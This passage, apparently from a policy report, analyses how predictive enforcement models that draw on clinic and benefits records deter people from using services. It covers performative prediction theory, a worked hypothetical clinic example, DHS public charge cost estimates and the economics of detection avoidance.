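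Avoiding HIV testing can also harm sexual partners, who had no part in that decision. The Toronto researchers estimated that a 7% drop in testing among men who have sex with men could raise HIV transmission by 18.5%, mostly because men who didn't know they were infected would go without the drugs that make them less infectious. The estimate leaves out men who said prosecution made them more likely to test, so it is more useful as a warning that a small drop in testing can cause a larger rise in transmission than as a forecast.

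## What prediction theory says when people can leave the data

People who stop going to a clinic also stop appearing in its new records. Anyone who uses those records to check a model is checking it only on the people who stayed. Computer scientists study problems like this under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the behaviour of the people it is about, and so changes their data.

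Most of the results in these papers are theorems and simulations about lenders, employers and online services. They deal with the effect of a model, not of record sharing or visible arrests, and none of the work discussed here measured whether people avoided clinics or benefits offices. The theory is still useful for identifying which losses a developer would miss if people did stay away.

### Data that depend on the model

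*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the basic framework. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. Each person has features *X*, such as their income, and an outcome *Y*, such as whether they repay a loan. *Z* is the pair (*X*, *Y*). Ordinary machine learning assumes that *Z* comes from a fixed population. The paper instead uses a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the mix of features and outcomes once model θ is in use. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

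The loss, ℓ(*Z*; θ), measures how wrong the model is about one person. Performative risk is the average loss on the population that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from D(θ) and E means the average.

To compare two models, we write R(φ, θ) for the average loss of model θ on the population that results from using model φ (phi), so PR(θ) = R(θ, θ).

A model θ′ is *stable* if R(θ′, θ′) ≤ R(θ′, θ) for every alternative θ, so a developer who retrains on current data has no reason to change it. A model θ′ is *optimal* if R(θ′, θ′) ≤ R(θ, θ) for every alternative θ, so no alternative would do better on the population it would produce than θ′ does on its own. A developer can check for stability with the data already collected, but finding the optimal model requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has tried.

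Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. There are two types of coin, *X* = 1 and *X* = −1, and the model's forecast of heads is ½ + θ*X*. The true chance of heads is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, where μ (mu) is the coin's own bias and ε (epsilon) is how strongly the forecast shifts the result in its own direction. The loss is the squared gap between forecast and result. The stable setting is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

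If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads for coins with *X* = 1, and the true chance under that model is also 75%. The optimal model forecasts 83%, although the true chance under it is only 77%. The overestimate makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which slightly lowers the average loss (0.183 against 0.188). A developer can therefore reduce performative risk by changing the population as well as by describing it better.

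Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if ε < γ/β. In this theorem, ε is the most the population can shift per unit of change in the model's settings, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, three rounds leave at most an eighth of the original distance.

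Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* is here the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. This is more reassuring for a bank whose customers adjust gradually than for a clinic, where a news story can frighten patients away all at once without any change to the model. The loss also covers only people who are in the data, so a model close to the optimum may not help those who have left.

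### A clinic that loses patients

D(θ) can describe a population that people have left, but the main case study in *Performative Prediction* is a bank whose applicants change their details to get a better score. All of them still apply. To allow for avoidance, let *a*(*x*, θ) be the chance that a person with features *x* still uses the service when model θ is in use. The features here include things that the person knows and the clinic may not, such as whether an authority is looking for them. If leaving changes who is in the data and nothing else, performative risk becomes

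PR(θ) = E[*a*(*X*, θ) × ℓ(*X*, *Y*; θ)] / E[*a*(*X*, θ)],

where both averages cover everyone eligible for the service. A person who is certain to stay away has *a* = 0 and so disappears from the top and bottom of the fraction. Losing people does not in itself raise the measured error, which falls if the model made more mistakes than average about those who left.

A hypothetical clinic serves 10,000 people, including 500 targets, the people an authority wants to find. A model run on the clinic's records flags 80% of the targets and mistakenly flags 4% of the others. When patients hear about the model, 40% of the targets and 10% of the others stop coming.

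| | Before people leave | After |
|---|---|---|
| Targets who attend | 500 | 300 |
| Others who attend | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| Targets found | 400 | 240 |
| Targets missed | 100 | 60 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 380 | 342 |
| Mistakes as a share of patients | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The model is no better than before, since it still misses 20% of the targets who attend and wrongly flags 4% of the other patients. Measured error falls because the model is wrong more often about targets, who now make up 3.4% of patients instead of 5%. It falls even though the authority finds 160 fewer targets through clinic records and 1,150 people have lost care.

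Of those 1,150 people, 950 were not targets. Each was much less likely to leave than a target, but non-targets outnumbered targets 19 to 1 at the start. A 10% loss among non-targets is plausible. Alsan and Yang estimated a loss of about one household in ten for food stamps, although they did not study a model.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls from 51% to 41%, which is a better warning here than a corrected error rate. Counting the 200 absent targets as missed would raise the error rate to 6.0% of the original 10,000 people, but it would also count the 950 others who left as successes, because the model did not flag them. The drop in attendance is also a better warning, if the evaluator checks it.

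Whether the measured error falls depends on who leaves. If 10% of each group had left, the error would have stayed at 4.8%, and if only non-targets had left, it would have risen. A falling error rate therefore doesn't show whether people are staying away.

### Retraining on the people who remain

Suppose the clinic model's developer can choose only between this model and one that flags nobody. The table shows the share of patients each model would misclassify.

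| | All 10,000 attend | Only 8,850 attend |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| A model that flags nobody | 5.0% | 3.4% |

Once people have left, the developer can get a lower error by flagging nobody, so retraining would end the flagging. If everyone heard about this and came back, flagging would again give the lower error, and retraining would bring it back. Neither model is stable, because the developer would keep switching between them. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between two forecasts forever.

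The original model is still the optimal one of the two. Its error is 4.5% on the patients who remain, compared with 5.0% for flagging nobody when everyone attends. That advantage of nearly 0.5 points would have been only 0.2 points if no patients had left.

An authority would probably consider missing a target worse than flagging somebody by mistake. If it counts each missed target as two errors, the original model's total is 580 when everyone attends, compared with 1,000 for flagging nobody. After people leave, the totals are 462 and 600. Under this weighting, the original model is both stable and optimal. The developer can retrain every year without finding a better model or learning that 1,150 people are missing.

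*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a "sampling feedback loop" in which a group shrinks in the data with each round of training and can disappear from it completely. Recent theory shows how wrong a model can become through this kind of loss.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a lender that sees repayments only from the people it lends to. In their starkest example, every applicant would repay. The model can rate one type of applicant, a tenth of the total, above or equal to the other type, but not below it. The lender lends only to the type it rates higher and sees all of them repay. Retraining then raises that type's rating as far as the settings allow, even if nobody changes their behaviour. With data on everybody, the lender would have rated the two types equally.

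One proposed remedy applies when the lender still knows the features of people it rejected. It assumes that each rejected person's chance of repaying lies within some range, and trains the model against the worst case in that range. The result of one round of this training can differ from the result of training on complete data by an amount that depends on how many people are unobserved and how wide the ranges are. A clinic could adapt this method for patients who left, because their details are still on last year's register. It could not do so for people who were too frightened to register, because it has no details for them.

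*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models people choosing between several services. With probability τ (tau), a person uses the service they are used to, and otherwise the one whose model predicts best for them. For any τ of at least one half, there are cases in which a service becomes very accurate for its own users but arbitrarily inaccurate for the whole population, even though a model that works well for everybody exists. Narang and colleagues suggest that services learn about missing users by querying one another's models. This could work for film recommendations but would be a poor idea for enforcement. If patients have moved to a free clinic that asks for no identification, collecting predictions about them from that clinic would give them a reason to leave it too.

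A pilot scheme may not reveal the problem either. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider models that affect a sample, the whole population or both. In their worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. For instance, a trial in three clinics might go smoothly because few patients have heard of it, but patients might start avoiding clinics once the national launch makes the news.

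Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how wrong a model can be after such a launch, using the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour. They illustrate the limits with German employment records and find that the more an agency changes people's outcomes by acting on its forecasts, the less it can safely conclude about everyone else. A routing app can count the drivers who changed route, but a clinic would have to compare its new records with an older list to count the patients who left.

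### Different reasons for leaving

In many of these models, people leave because a service works badly for them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had in mind things like a speech recogniser that struggles with some accents. If group *k* has λ (lambda) users and an average loss of *R*, its size in the next round is

λ × ν(*R*) + *b*.

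Here ν (nu) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and *b* is the number of new users. In earlier sections, *b* was the benefit of a visit.

If two groups each gain 100 users a year, and one loses 5% of its users a year while the other loses 10%, they settle at 2,000 and 1,000 users. The smaller group then makes up only a third of the training data, so retraining gives its errors less weight and more of its members may leave. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations were enough to make the groups unequal, and after 500 rounds one had almost disappeared from the data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that such gaps can also reinforce themselves when people leave over unequal treatment within their own group.

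This fits the clinic's non-targets reasonably well, since a false flag is an error that harms them. The opposite is true of the targets, who benefit when the model makes a mistake about them and leave because it might identify them correctly.

The difference matters for the remedy Hashimoto and colleagues propose, which is to train for the group with the highest loss instead of for the average. When they tried it on a text autocomplete task with online workers, users in the minority group were more satisfied on average. In the clinic, the targets have the highest error, at 20%, so the same method could make the model better at finding them and give them more reason to leave.

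*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to avoidance, because people in its model decide whether to take part at all. A firm screens job applicants with a classifier, and those who pass then take a costly test. The firm publishes the classifier's precision for each group of applicants, and members of a group apply only if that precision is at least *c*, the cost of the test as a fraction of the value of the job.

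The firm calculates its error only over people who apply, so it can lower that error by discouraging applications from groups that are hard to judge. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the share of qualified people in every group is below *c*, a sufficiently flexible classifier with the lowest error leaves just one group applying. They tested this using real data on people's characteristics, but simulated the decisions to apply. In one test with *c* = 0.7, a conventional classifier was 85.2% accurate, and on average three of the four groups applied. A classifier trained to anticipate people's decisions was 91.1% accurate, but only about one group applied.

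A firm can produce this result unintentionally by minimising error among applicants. The developer of an enforcement model could cause something similar at a clinic, although patients, unlike job applicants, hope the model won't select them. Requiring the classifier to select the same share of each group reduces the firm's power to decide who applies, but doesn't guarantee that everyone will apply.

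Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, look at people who stay in the data and are worse off for it. Their "social burden" is the average expense or effort that people who deserve a favourable decision would need to get one. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and some applicants open extra credit lines to look safer. The lender responds by requiring 60%. An honest applicant at 55% now has to open extra credit lines too or go without the loan.

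Milli and colleagues prove that the social burden rises whenever a lender in this position becomes more accurate than it would be at the old bar. They assume that the lender publishes its classifier, that looking like a better risk takes more money or effort, and that people respond in the way that is best for them. They admit that real people are unlikely to respond that way.

Their idea of burden fits the clinic example better than their theorem does. The people who deserve a favourable decision are the 9,500 non-targets, and 950 of them gave up care to avoid being flagged. Losing that care is a burden, but it arose without the authority making anything stricter.

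### Aims other than accuracy

A developer who minimises error makes a choice about whose welfare counts. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that maximising accuracy is the same as maximising total welfare if each person gains a fixed amount from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one. When clinic records feed an enforcement model, this would mean that targets benefit from being found and that the welfare total includes no loss for patients who leave.

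*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) distinguishes forecasting an outcome from trying to change it. A school that wants accurate forecasts of who will graduate can minimise the loss (*ŷ* − *y*)², where *ŷ* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the pupil graduates and 0 if not. If it wants more pupils to graduate, it can instead minimise 1 − *y*, which ignores the accuracy of the forecast. Kim and Perdomo prove that a single predictor can support good decisions for many such aims, so the school doesn't have to choose one before training the predictor.

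The proof assumes that outcomes can change but the mix of people stays the same, so it doesn't allow for people leaving. A clinic could partly address this by starting from last year's register and treating continued attendance as the outcome. The mix of people is then fixed, and keeping more patients attending can be treated like any other aim.

The method needs data from decisions made at random, which for an enforcement model could mean investigating people at random. It also assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, but patients may leave because of what happened to a neighbour, without knowing whether the model flagged them.

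Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, events given a 50% chance happen half the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts are always achievable, however people respond to them, but can have the worst possible performative risk, which is the expected error once people have responded. Suppose the chance of an event is always whatever the forecaster announces. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but gives no information about whether the event will happen, while a forecast of 100% would also be calibrated and would never be wrong.

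*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) describes a direct conflict between accuracy and welfare. It models a group that avoids a disaster only if enough members contribute. Imagine ten people who need five of them to build a flood wall. All ten see a forecast of who will help and believe it. Helping takes effort, so each person helps only if the forecast shows exactly four others helping, because their own effort then decides whether the wall goes up.

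If a forecast names exactly five people who will help build the town's flood wall, they help and the wall gets built. If it names seven, everyone decides their help is unnecessary and nobody turns up. The forecaster then retrains and predicts that nobody will help, which is perfectly accurate but leaves the town to flood. Góis and colleagues prove that in a fully connected group that completely trusts the forecast, retraining for accuracy leads to the lowest welfare from most starting points. They also show in simulations that a forecaster who knows how people respond can raise welfare by giving up some accuracy.

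Something similar could happen to health services even without an enforcement model. If a health department forecasts low attendance in a neighbourhood where people are frightened and cuts the clinic's hours, attendance will probably fall, and the forecast will look accurate.

*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (2025) addresses the problem more directly for online platforms. It distinguishes the loss from making poor decisions for current users from the loss due to having a smaller or different set of users. A short-sighted policy ignores the second loss. The proposed alternative accounts for the population that each policy would eventually produce, and lets the platform choose how much weight to give that future population. This requires an estimate of how people will respond, and hardly anybody has one for enforcement models.

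### When people react to rumour

Most of this theory assumes that people have some knowledge of the model. Milli and colleagues assume that they read the classifier, and Horowitz and colleagues assume that they look up its precision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) states that any model of strategic behaviour must assume people can anticipate the rule and respond to it. The evidence on avoidance is quite different. Pupils on the Pasco County sheriff's list did not know that it existed, and patients who dropped Medicaid in 2025 talked about raids and data transfers, not address scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies cases where users have only an imprecise idea of the model as a neglected area.

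The distribution map can account for some of this, because it doesn't require people to be well informed or rational. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), another survey, notes that performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly people respond, rather than on what they want. But people may not respond smoothly to rumour. They may keep attending a clinic after a large change to a secret model, then stay away after a single arrest in its car park.

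Suppose the clinic's patients have heard only that an authority gets their records, so they would react the same way whether the model flagged 4% of non-targets or 2%. Participation, *a*(*x*, θ), is then the same for every θ, and so is the population. Perdomo and colleagues point out that stable and optimal models coincide in this case, and the problem becomes ordinary machine learning. There is no performativity by the formal definition, but 1,150 people are still missing. Halving the false flags would cut measured error to 2.6% without bringing any of them back.

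An evaluator can avoid this trap by including "no system" among the options. Comparing attendance with no system to attendance with the system in use shows how much avoidance the whole system causes, which in the example is 11.5% of patients, or 1,150 people. Comparing attendance under record sharing and arrests alone to attendance when the model is added shows how much the model causes. If 1,000 of the 1,150 would have left because of sharing and arrests, the model accounts for only 150, and a better model could bring back at most those 150.

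While the model is secret, *a* is close to 1 for everyone, so an evaluator sees no avoidance. The loss of data may come all at once when a journalist finds out, and it may be larger than if doctors had told patients at the start, as in Sugarman and colleagues' HIV survey.

The theory also explains spillover poorly. Nearly five non-targets leave the hypothetical clinic for every target who does. In much of this work, each person responds only to their own features and their own prediction, so a citizen who has never been at risk should have no reason to leave. Alsan and Yang found that food stamp use fell even among families made up entirely of citizens. To describe this, *a* would have to depend on what has happened to a person's relatives and neighbours. Góis and colleagues do connect people to one another, but through a shared task rather than fear.

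Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that a developer can sometimes measure the effect of predictions from past data, for example if the predictions were recorded and included some randomness. Avoidance involves spillovers and changes in who appears in the data, both of which they leave to future work.

People may also keep reacting to a system that no longer exists. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) describes a population that depends on its own past as well as on the current model, and in which some groups learn about changes later than others. In one version, a fraction δ (delta) of the population catches up with the current model in each round, and the rest carry on as before. If the clinic switched its model off and δ were 20% a year, about 590 of the 1,150 people would still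 be avoiding the clinic three years later. A developer who retrained during those years would be fitting a new model to a population still avoiding the old one.

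## How to count the losses when judging a predictive system

An official deciding whether a model may search clinic records has to weigh the extra people it would find against the care patients would give up. No agency appears to have published that calculation for an enforcement model. But US officials have had to estimate how many people other policies frighten out of public programmes, and those estimates are a useful place to start, partly because others can learn from their mistakes.

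### The budget office's rating

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) takes avoidance into account because the government spends less when fewer people enrol. In *The role of nonfinancial factors*, CBO analysts Hong and Hopkins (2026) sort the non-financial influences on health coverage by how much they change take-up. They call a change of 1 to 5 percentage points small and a change of more than 10 large. They rate chilling effects from immigration policy as large among people in households with immigrants, in the same class as automatic enrolment.

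That is more than four times the fall in food stamp use that Alsan and Yang attributed to Secure Communities. Hong and Hopkins warn that there is less evidence on attitudes than on paperwork, and that they rated the size of published effects, not the quality of the evidence. The 9.6% survey figure they quote for the public charge rule is just below their threshold for a large effect. Their category covers immigration policy in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from arrests, record sharing or a model.

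CBO's work on another policy is a better guide to method. A 2025 law requires some people on Medicaid to work or do something similar. According to Hong and Hopkins, CBO expects 2.9 million people to lose coverage in 2034 because they don't meet the requirement, and another 2.8 million to lose it because applying will involve more steps, even though they meet the requirement or are exempt. An evaluator of an enforcement model likewise needs to count the people it is meant to affect separately from those it affects by accident.

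### Estimates for the public charge rule

The public charge rules for green card applicants have led to unusually detailed official estimates of avoidance, though these don't concern arrests or models.

DHS's *Public Charge Ground of Inadmissibility* (2025), the proposal that led to the current rule, explains how the department made its earlier estimates. In 2019, DHS assumed that 2.5% of benefit recipients in households with noncitizens would leave their programme or not enrol. In 2022 it used 3.1%. It calculated both figures by dividing the number of people who obtain a green card from inside the country each year by the number of noncitizens living there. In effect, DHS assumed that every applicant's household would give up benefits and that nobody else would.

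This method doesn't measure fear. If more people got green cards next year, the estimate would rise even if everyone became less afraid.

In 2025, DHS kept the old method for its low estimate, which was now 3.3%. For its high estimate, it averaged the results of recent studies and got 17.3%. It used the midpoint, 10.3%, as its main estimate. At that rate, about 950,000 people would go without benefits, and another 35,000 households would go without rental assistance. The number of people would be about 306,000 at the low rate and 1.6 million at the high rate.

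DHS was right to publish a range, but the midpoint isn't a best estimate because it combines a count of green cards with an average of survey answers. Some of the surveys behind the high figure also collected answers about whole families, so they don't give the share of people who left.

The number of people who could leave a programme matters as much as the rate at which they leave. DHS assumed that 6.61% of households on benefits include a noncitizen, because noncitizens make up 6.61% of the population. Given its figures for household size, that puts about 8% of recipients in such households. The department made its public charge rule final in July 2026. *DHS Finalizes Expanded Public Charge Definition Used in Immigration Applications*, from the association of US medical schools (AAMC), reports an estimate that 626,000 people a year will leave or forgo Medicaid. KFF's *New Public Charge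 Policies Will Likely Lead to Decreased Enrollment* (2026) gives 1.4 million for Medicaid and CHIP, a smaller programme for children, at a rate of 10%. The lower estimate uses almost the same rate, so KFF must have started with roughly twice as many people at risk.

### Lost benefits as transfers

DHS estimated in 2025 that its rule would reduce benefit payments by $8.97 billion a year, $5.29 billion of it federal money and $3.68 billion state money. The total looks too high on DHS's own assumptions. DHS put the states' share of the Medicaid and CHIP reduction at $2.38 billion, assumed that the federal government pays for food stamps, cash welfare and rental aid in full, and had no figure for what states add to SSI. It seems to have reached $3.68 billion by applying Medicaid's cost-sharing ratio to every programme. Without that error, the total is about $7.7 billion. 80 Million's *What the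 New Public Charge Rule Means for Health Care* gives the final rule's figures as $7.71 billion in federal money and $13.05 billion in all. The federal share is about the same as in the 2025 estimate, so the final rule probably repeats the error.

DHS called these sums transfers, meaning they move money between groups without changing society's total resources. If a family loses $2,000 in food stamps, taxpayers keep $2,000, and the two cancel out. This treatment is standard in US cost-benefit analysis and correct for the money itself.

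DHS valued the time it takes to read the new rule at $96 to $144 per reader, but put no value on what happens to people who lose benefits. It listed malnutrition, missed prescriptions, the spread of infectious disease, unpaid hospital bills and lower educational attainment as possible effects. It also mentioned an academic's estimate, from a court case over the 2019 rule, that as many as 3.2 million fewer people might receive Medicaid and 4,000 more people might die each year, or one death for every 800 people who lose coverage.

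The American Public Health Association and Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2025), joined by 65 public health scholars, told DHS that its analysis understated the harm. Georgetown CCF (2025), a children's health policy centre, made a similar complaint about the enrolment estimates. Georgetown CCF's *Trump Administration Issues Final Public Charge Rule And Ignores Public Comments* (2026) counts 8,846 comments on the proposal, which DHS adopted without substantive changes. The rule took effect on 18 September, while New York lawmakers were suing to stop it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration's public charge rule for immigrants goes into effect* (2026).

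### The clinic with and without its records

The hypothetical clinic in the previous section had 10,000 patients, 500 of them targets, and 1,150 patients left when they heard about the model. The fairest way to judge the model is to compare it with the same system without the clinic's records. Comparing it with no enforcement would be wrong if the authority would carry on searching in other ways.

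Suppose the authority is looking for 500 people and could find 40% of them, or 200, through other records such as vehicle registrations. Adding the clinic's records would let it find 80% of the targets who are patients there. A forecast made before launch, while all 500 still attend the clinic, would predict 400 detections, a gain of 200.

After the news gets out, only 300 targets still attend, and the system finds 240 of them. It also finds 80 of the 200 who left, because they still own cars. That makes 320 in total, so the clinic's records have added 120 detections, not 200. For each added detection, 9.6 people have lost their care (1,150 / 120). If a year's care is worth $2,000 to a patient, the avoidance loss, meaning what people lose by staying away because of an enforcement system, is about $19,000 per added detection.

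False flags add to the cost. Assume that the system without clinic records wrongly flags 2% of the 9,500 non-targets, or 190 people. With clinic records it wrongly flags 4% of the 8,550 who still attend and 2% of the 950 who left, which makes 361. If each of the 171 extra mistakes costs somebody $3,000 in lost wages, legal fees and officers' time, they add about $4,300 per extra detection. In general, the cost of each extra detection is

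(*A* × *v* + *F* × *c*) / *D*,

where *A* is the number of people who lose care because of the system, *v* is what the care is worth, *F* is the number of extra false flags, *c* is the cost of each, and *D* is the number of extra detections. In this case it is about $23,400. The forecast that kept everyone in the clinic would have put it at $2,850, because it expected more detections and no lost care.

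Whether $23,400 per detection is too much depends on whom the authority finds. About one in ten of Operation Talon's early arrests was for a violent crime. If the same were true here and only those arrests were worth making, the clinic's records would add 12 useful detections at about $234,000 each. The authority might have found some of the 120 a few months later without the records, which would then only have saved time.

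### Changing the assumptions

Nobody would know most of these numbers before launch, so the result should be a range. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extra detections | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 120 | $23,400 |
| 5% of non-targets leave, not 10% | 120 | $15,800 |
| 20% of non-targets leave | 120 | $38,800 |
| Other records find 20% of targets, not 40% | 180 | $15,600 |
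| Other records find 60% of targets | 60 | $46,900 |
| Targets who leave also become harder to find elsewhere (20%) | 80 | $35,200 |
| 400 of the 1,150 would have stayed away anyway because of arrests | 120 | $16,800 |

If 5% of non-targets leave and the authority can find 20% of targets through other records, the cost is about $10,500. If 20% of non-targets leave and it can find 60% of targets that way, the cost is $77,600. The quality of the authority's existing records affects the cost about as much as fear does, and the authority can check that quality before using any clinic files.

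Avoidance is harder to predict. An evaluator can borrow rates from earlier studies but has to match them to the change the clinic's patients would face. Alsan and Yang's result is for fingerprint sharing combined with deportations, and DHS's 10.3% is for a green card rule. Neither directly estimates what happens when a model starts to search medical records, so a sensible evaluator would use a wide range, perhaps 3% to 20%.

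Spillover can also affect people who aren't on the clinic's register, and the clinic's attendance figures would not include them. If 240 children of the people who left stop seeing a doctor elsewhere, and each child's care is also worth $2,000 a year, the cost of each extra detection rises by $4,000.

A one-year trial is hard to reverse because people may keep avoiding services after the system is shut down. If a fifth of those still away return each year, the clinic's former patients miss 1,150 patient-years of care in the first year, 920 in the second and so on, for a total of 5,750. The 120 extra detections then cost about $96,000 each in lost care alone.

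The $2,000 value placed on care may also be far too low. DHS mentioned an estimate of one extra death per 800 people who lose Medicaid. At that rate, there would be about 1.4 extra deaths a year among the 1,150 people who left the clinic. At $10 million per life, a little below what US agencies commonly use, that is about $120,000 per extra detection. The rate comes from a court filing about insurance, and losing one clinic is probably less dangerous than losing all coverage, but even a tenth of the rate would add $12,000 per extra detection. An evaluator who includes these deaths should remove the part of the $2,000 that already reflects better health, to avoid counting the same harm twice.

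### The cost of hiding

Economists have long studied a related problem, in which offenders spend money to avoid getting caught. In the standard theory, which goes back to Gary Becker (1968), the state can save money on detection by catching few people and punishing them severely. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one when offenders can pay to lower their chance of getting caught.

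A smaller penalty can give the authority a better chance of catching someone. Suppose a wanted man faces a penalty equivalent to losing $40,000, and his chance of being caught is 10% if he uses the clinic and 4% if he doesn't. Going raises his expected penalty by $2,400, which is more than the $2,000 his care is worth to him, so he stays away. If the penalty were $30,000, going would add only $1,800, so he would keep his appointment and face the 10% chance of being caught.

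Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that resources spent on hiding are a waste for society, just as resources spent on searching are, although enforcement theory usually counts only the searching. He had company fraud in mind, where firms pay people to shred documents and managers avoid writing down things they would be better off remembering. A patient who misses a medical appointment to avoid leaving a record likewise gives up something useful. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, argues more broadly that such lost opportunities are hard to observe but may be very large in total.

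The state can't easily ban this sort of hiding. It can prosecute someone for shredding evidence but not for skipping a blood test. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* finds that punishing some ways of hiding doesn't necessarily reduce hiding overall.

Sanchirico would rather make hiding less effective than punish it. With clinics, the authority could do that by leaving medical records out of the search. A wanted man would then gain nothing by staying away. Sanchirico doesn't discuss this case. His proposals are mostly about questioning witnesses and getting conspirators to keep evidence against each other, but the same reasoning applies well to clinics.

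In a footnote, he says that innocent people also try to avoid wrongful prosecution, but put less effort into it than the guilty do. This is true of each person in the clinic example but not of the total, because most of the people who leave are not targets.

### Does avoidance mean that deterrence is working?

A supporter of the model might argue, with some reason, that frightened targets are a sign of success. If the search excludes clinic records, the wanted man gets his care and faces an expected penalty of $1,600 (4% of $40,000). If it includes them, he also loses $2,000 of care, so being wanted costs him $3,600. If people know this in advance, a few may avoid doing whatever would put them on the list.

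Sanchirico explains that hiding weakens deterrence by lowering the chance of punishment, but also strengthens it because hiding is unpleasant and expensive. This man is no easier to find than before, so the whole increase in deterrence comes from losing his doctor. A government that wanted to punish people by withholding medical care would have to defend that policy openly, and it could hardly defend applying it to the 950 non-targets, who have nothing to be deterred from.

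Immigration enforcement complicates counting these losses because many officials want people without legal status to leave the country. If losing care makes some of these people leave, those officials will count that as a gain. They would need evidence of departures to show this, and a drop in clinic attendance doesn't measure departures.

Losses are even harder to count with benefit fraud. When applications fall after an agency introduces fraud scoring, the missing applicants may be cheats who have given up, honest people who are scared of making a mistake, or both. The agency can get some idea of the mix by thoroughly checking a random sample of claims from before and after the launch. Suppose 5% of 10,000 claims were false before, and 4% of 9,000 are false afterwards. The fraud rate has fallen, but there are 860 fewer honest claims and only 140 fewer false ones, a loss of about six honest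 claims for every false one.

### Whose losses count, and whose savings

Because some people will object to counting the care a wanted person loses, an evaluator can publish the cost per extra detection both with and without it and let readers decide. Leaving out the 200 targets lowers the figure from $23,400 to $20,100, so the choice makes less difference than it might seem. The objection is not very convincing for medical care, because care isn't a profit from the offence and an untreated infection can spread to people who have done nothing wrong.

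The argument about savings is stronger. If the public pays for the clinic, it saves money when patients stay away. If each patient's care costs $1,500 a year to provide, the net loss to society from each absence falls from $2,000 to $500, and the total cost per extra detection falls from $23,400 to about $9,100. The higher figure fairly measures what patients and wrongly flagged people lose, but it overstates the net loss to society whenever absences free up staff and medicines for someone else.

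That saving may not last if the patients end up in an emergency department, and it goes to taxpayers rather than to the patients. DHS acknowledged that an extra dollar tends to do more good in a poor household, so moving money away from poor households can lower total well-being even if others gain the same amount. The evaluator should therefore list patients' losses and taxpayers' savings separately, then give the net figure.

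DHS went further and listed a drop in the number of noncitizens relying on public benefits as a benefit of its rule. USCIS's *US Citizenship and Immigration Services Rescinds 2022 Public Charge Regulation*, from the DHS agency that decides green card applications, says that Congress wants immigrants to be self-reliant. Elected governments may pursue that political goal. But DHS also wrote that its estimates "relate predominantly" to people who are not subject to the public charge test. A citizen child who goes without Medicaid has not become self-reliant, and Congress decided that the child should have the coverage. Savings from eligible people staying away are therefore not a gain in themselves, because if they were, the programme would do best by enrolling nobody.

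### Who answers for mistaken fear?

The public charge rule frightened far more people than it harmed directly. While the 2019 version was in force, DHS denied about 88 green card applications made inside the country on public charge grounds. Only three denials were based on the rule's new test of a person's overall circumstances, and DHS later reopened and approved all three applications. DHS also cites a 2021 Urban Institute survey in which 20.6% of respondents reported avoiding programmes such as Medicaid and food stamps because of green card worries. This avoidance may partly explain the low number of denials, since some applicants gave up their benefits before those benefits could count against them. But that can't explain why people who would never face the test also gave up benefits.

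If people would have kept using a service had the predictive system not existed, an evaluator has to count their absence as a loss caused by the system, whether or not their fear was correct. The loss counts even if the agency isn't to blame for it. An agency might reasonably say that it isn't responsible for rumours, and advocates and journalists can also cause alarm when they publicise a rule, even accurately.

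Blame depends more on what the agency knew and could have done. DHS wrote in its proposal that removing definitions from the rule "may lead to public confusion or misunderstanding" and reduce participation among people who weren't subject to it. LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit services for older people, reports that DHS acknowledged the problem again in the final rule and promised guidance. KFF's *New Guidance on Public Charge Determinations Does Not Specify Key Concepts* finds that the guidance left the main terms vague. KFF estimates that between 560,000 and 1.7 million citizen children could lose coverage because of the rule and other immigration-related fears. An agency that predicts a misunderstanding and could reduce it, but leaves the wording vague, is responsible for a good part of the resulting losses.

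The authority could test this cheaply in the clinic. A $20,000 leaflet campaign explaining whose records the model searches would restore $600,000 of care a year if it brought back 300 patients. The leaflet would have to be true, and patients would have to believe it.

### What the rules require

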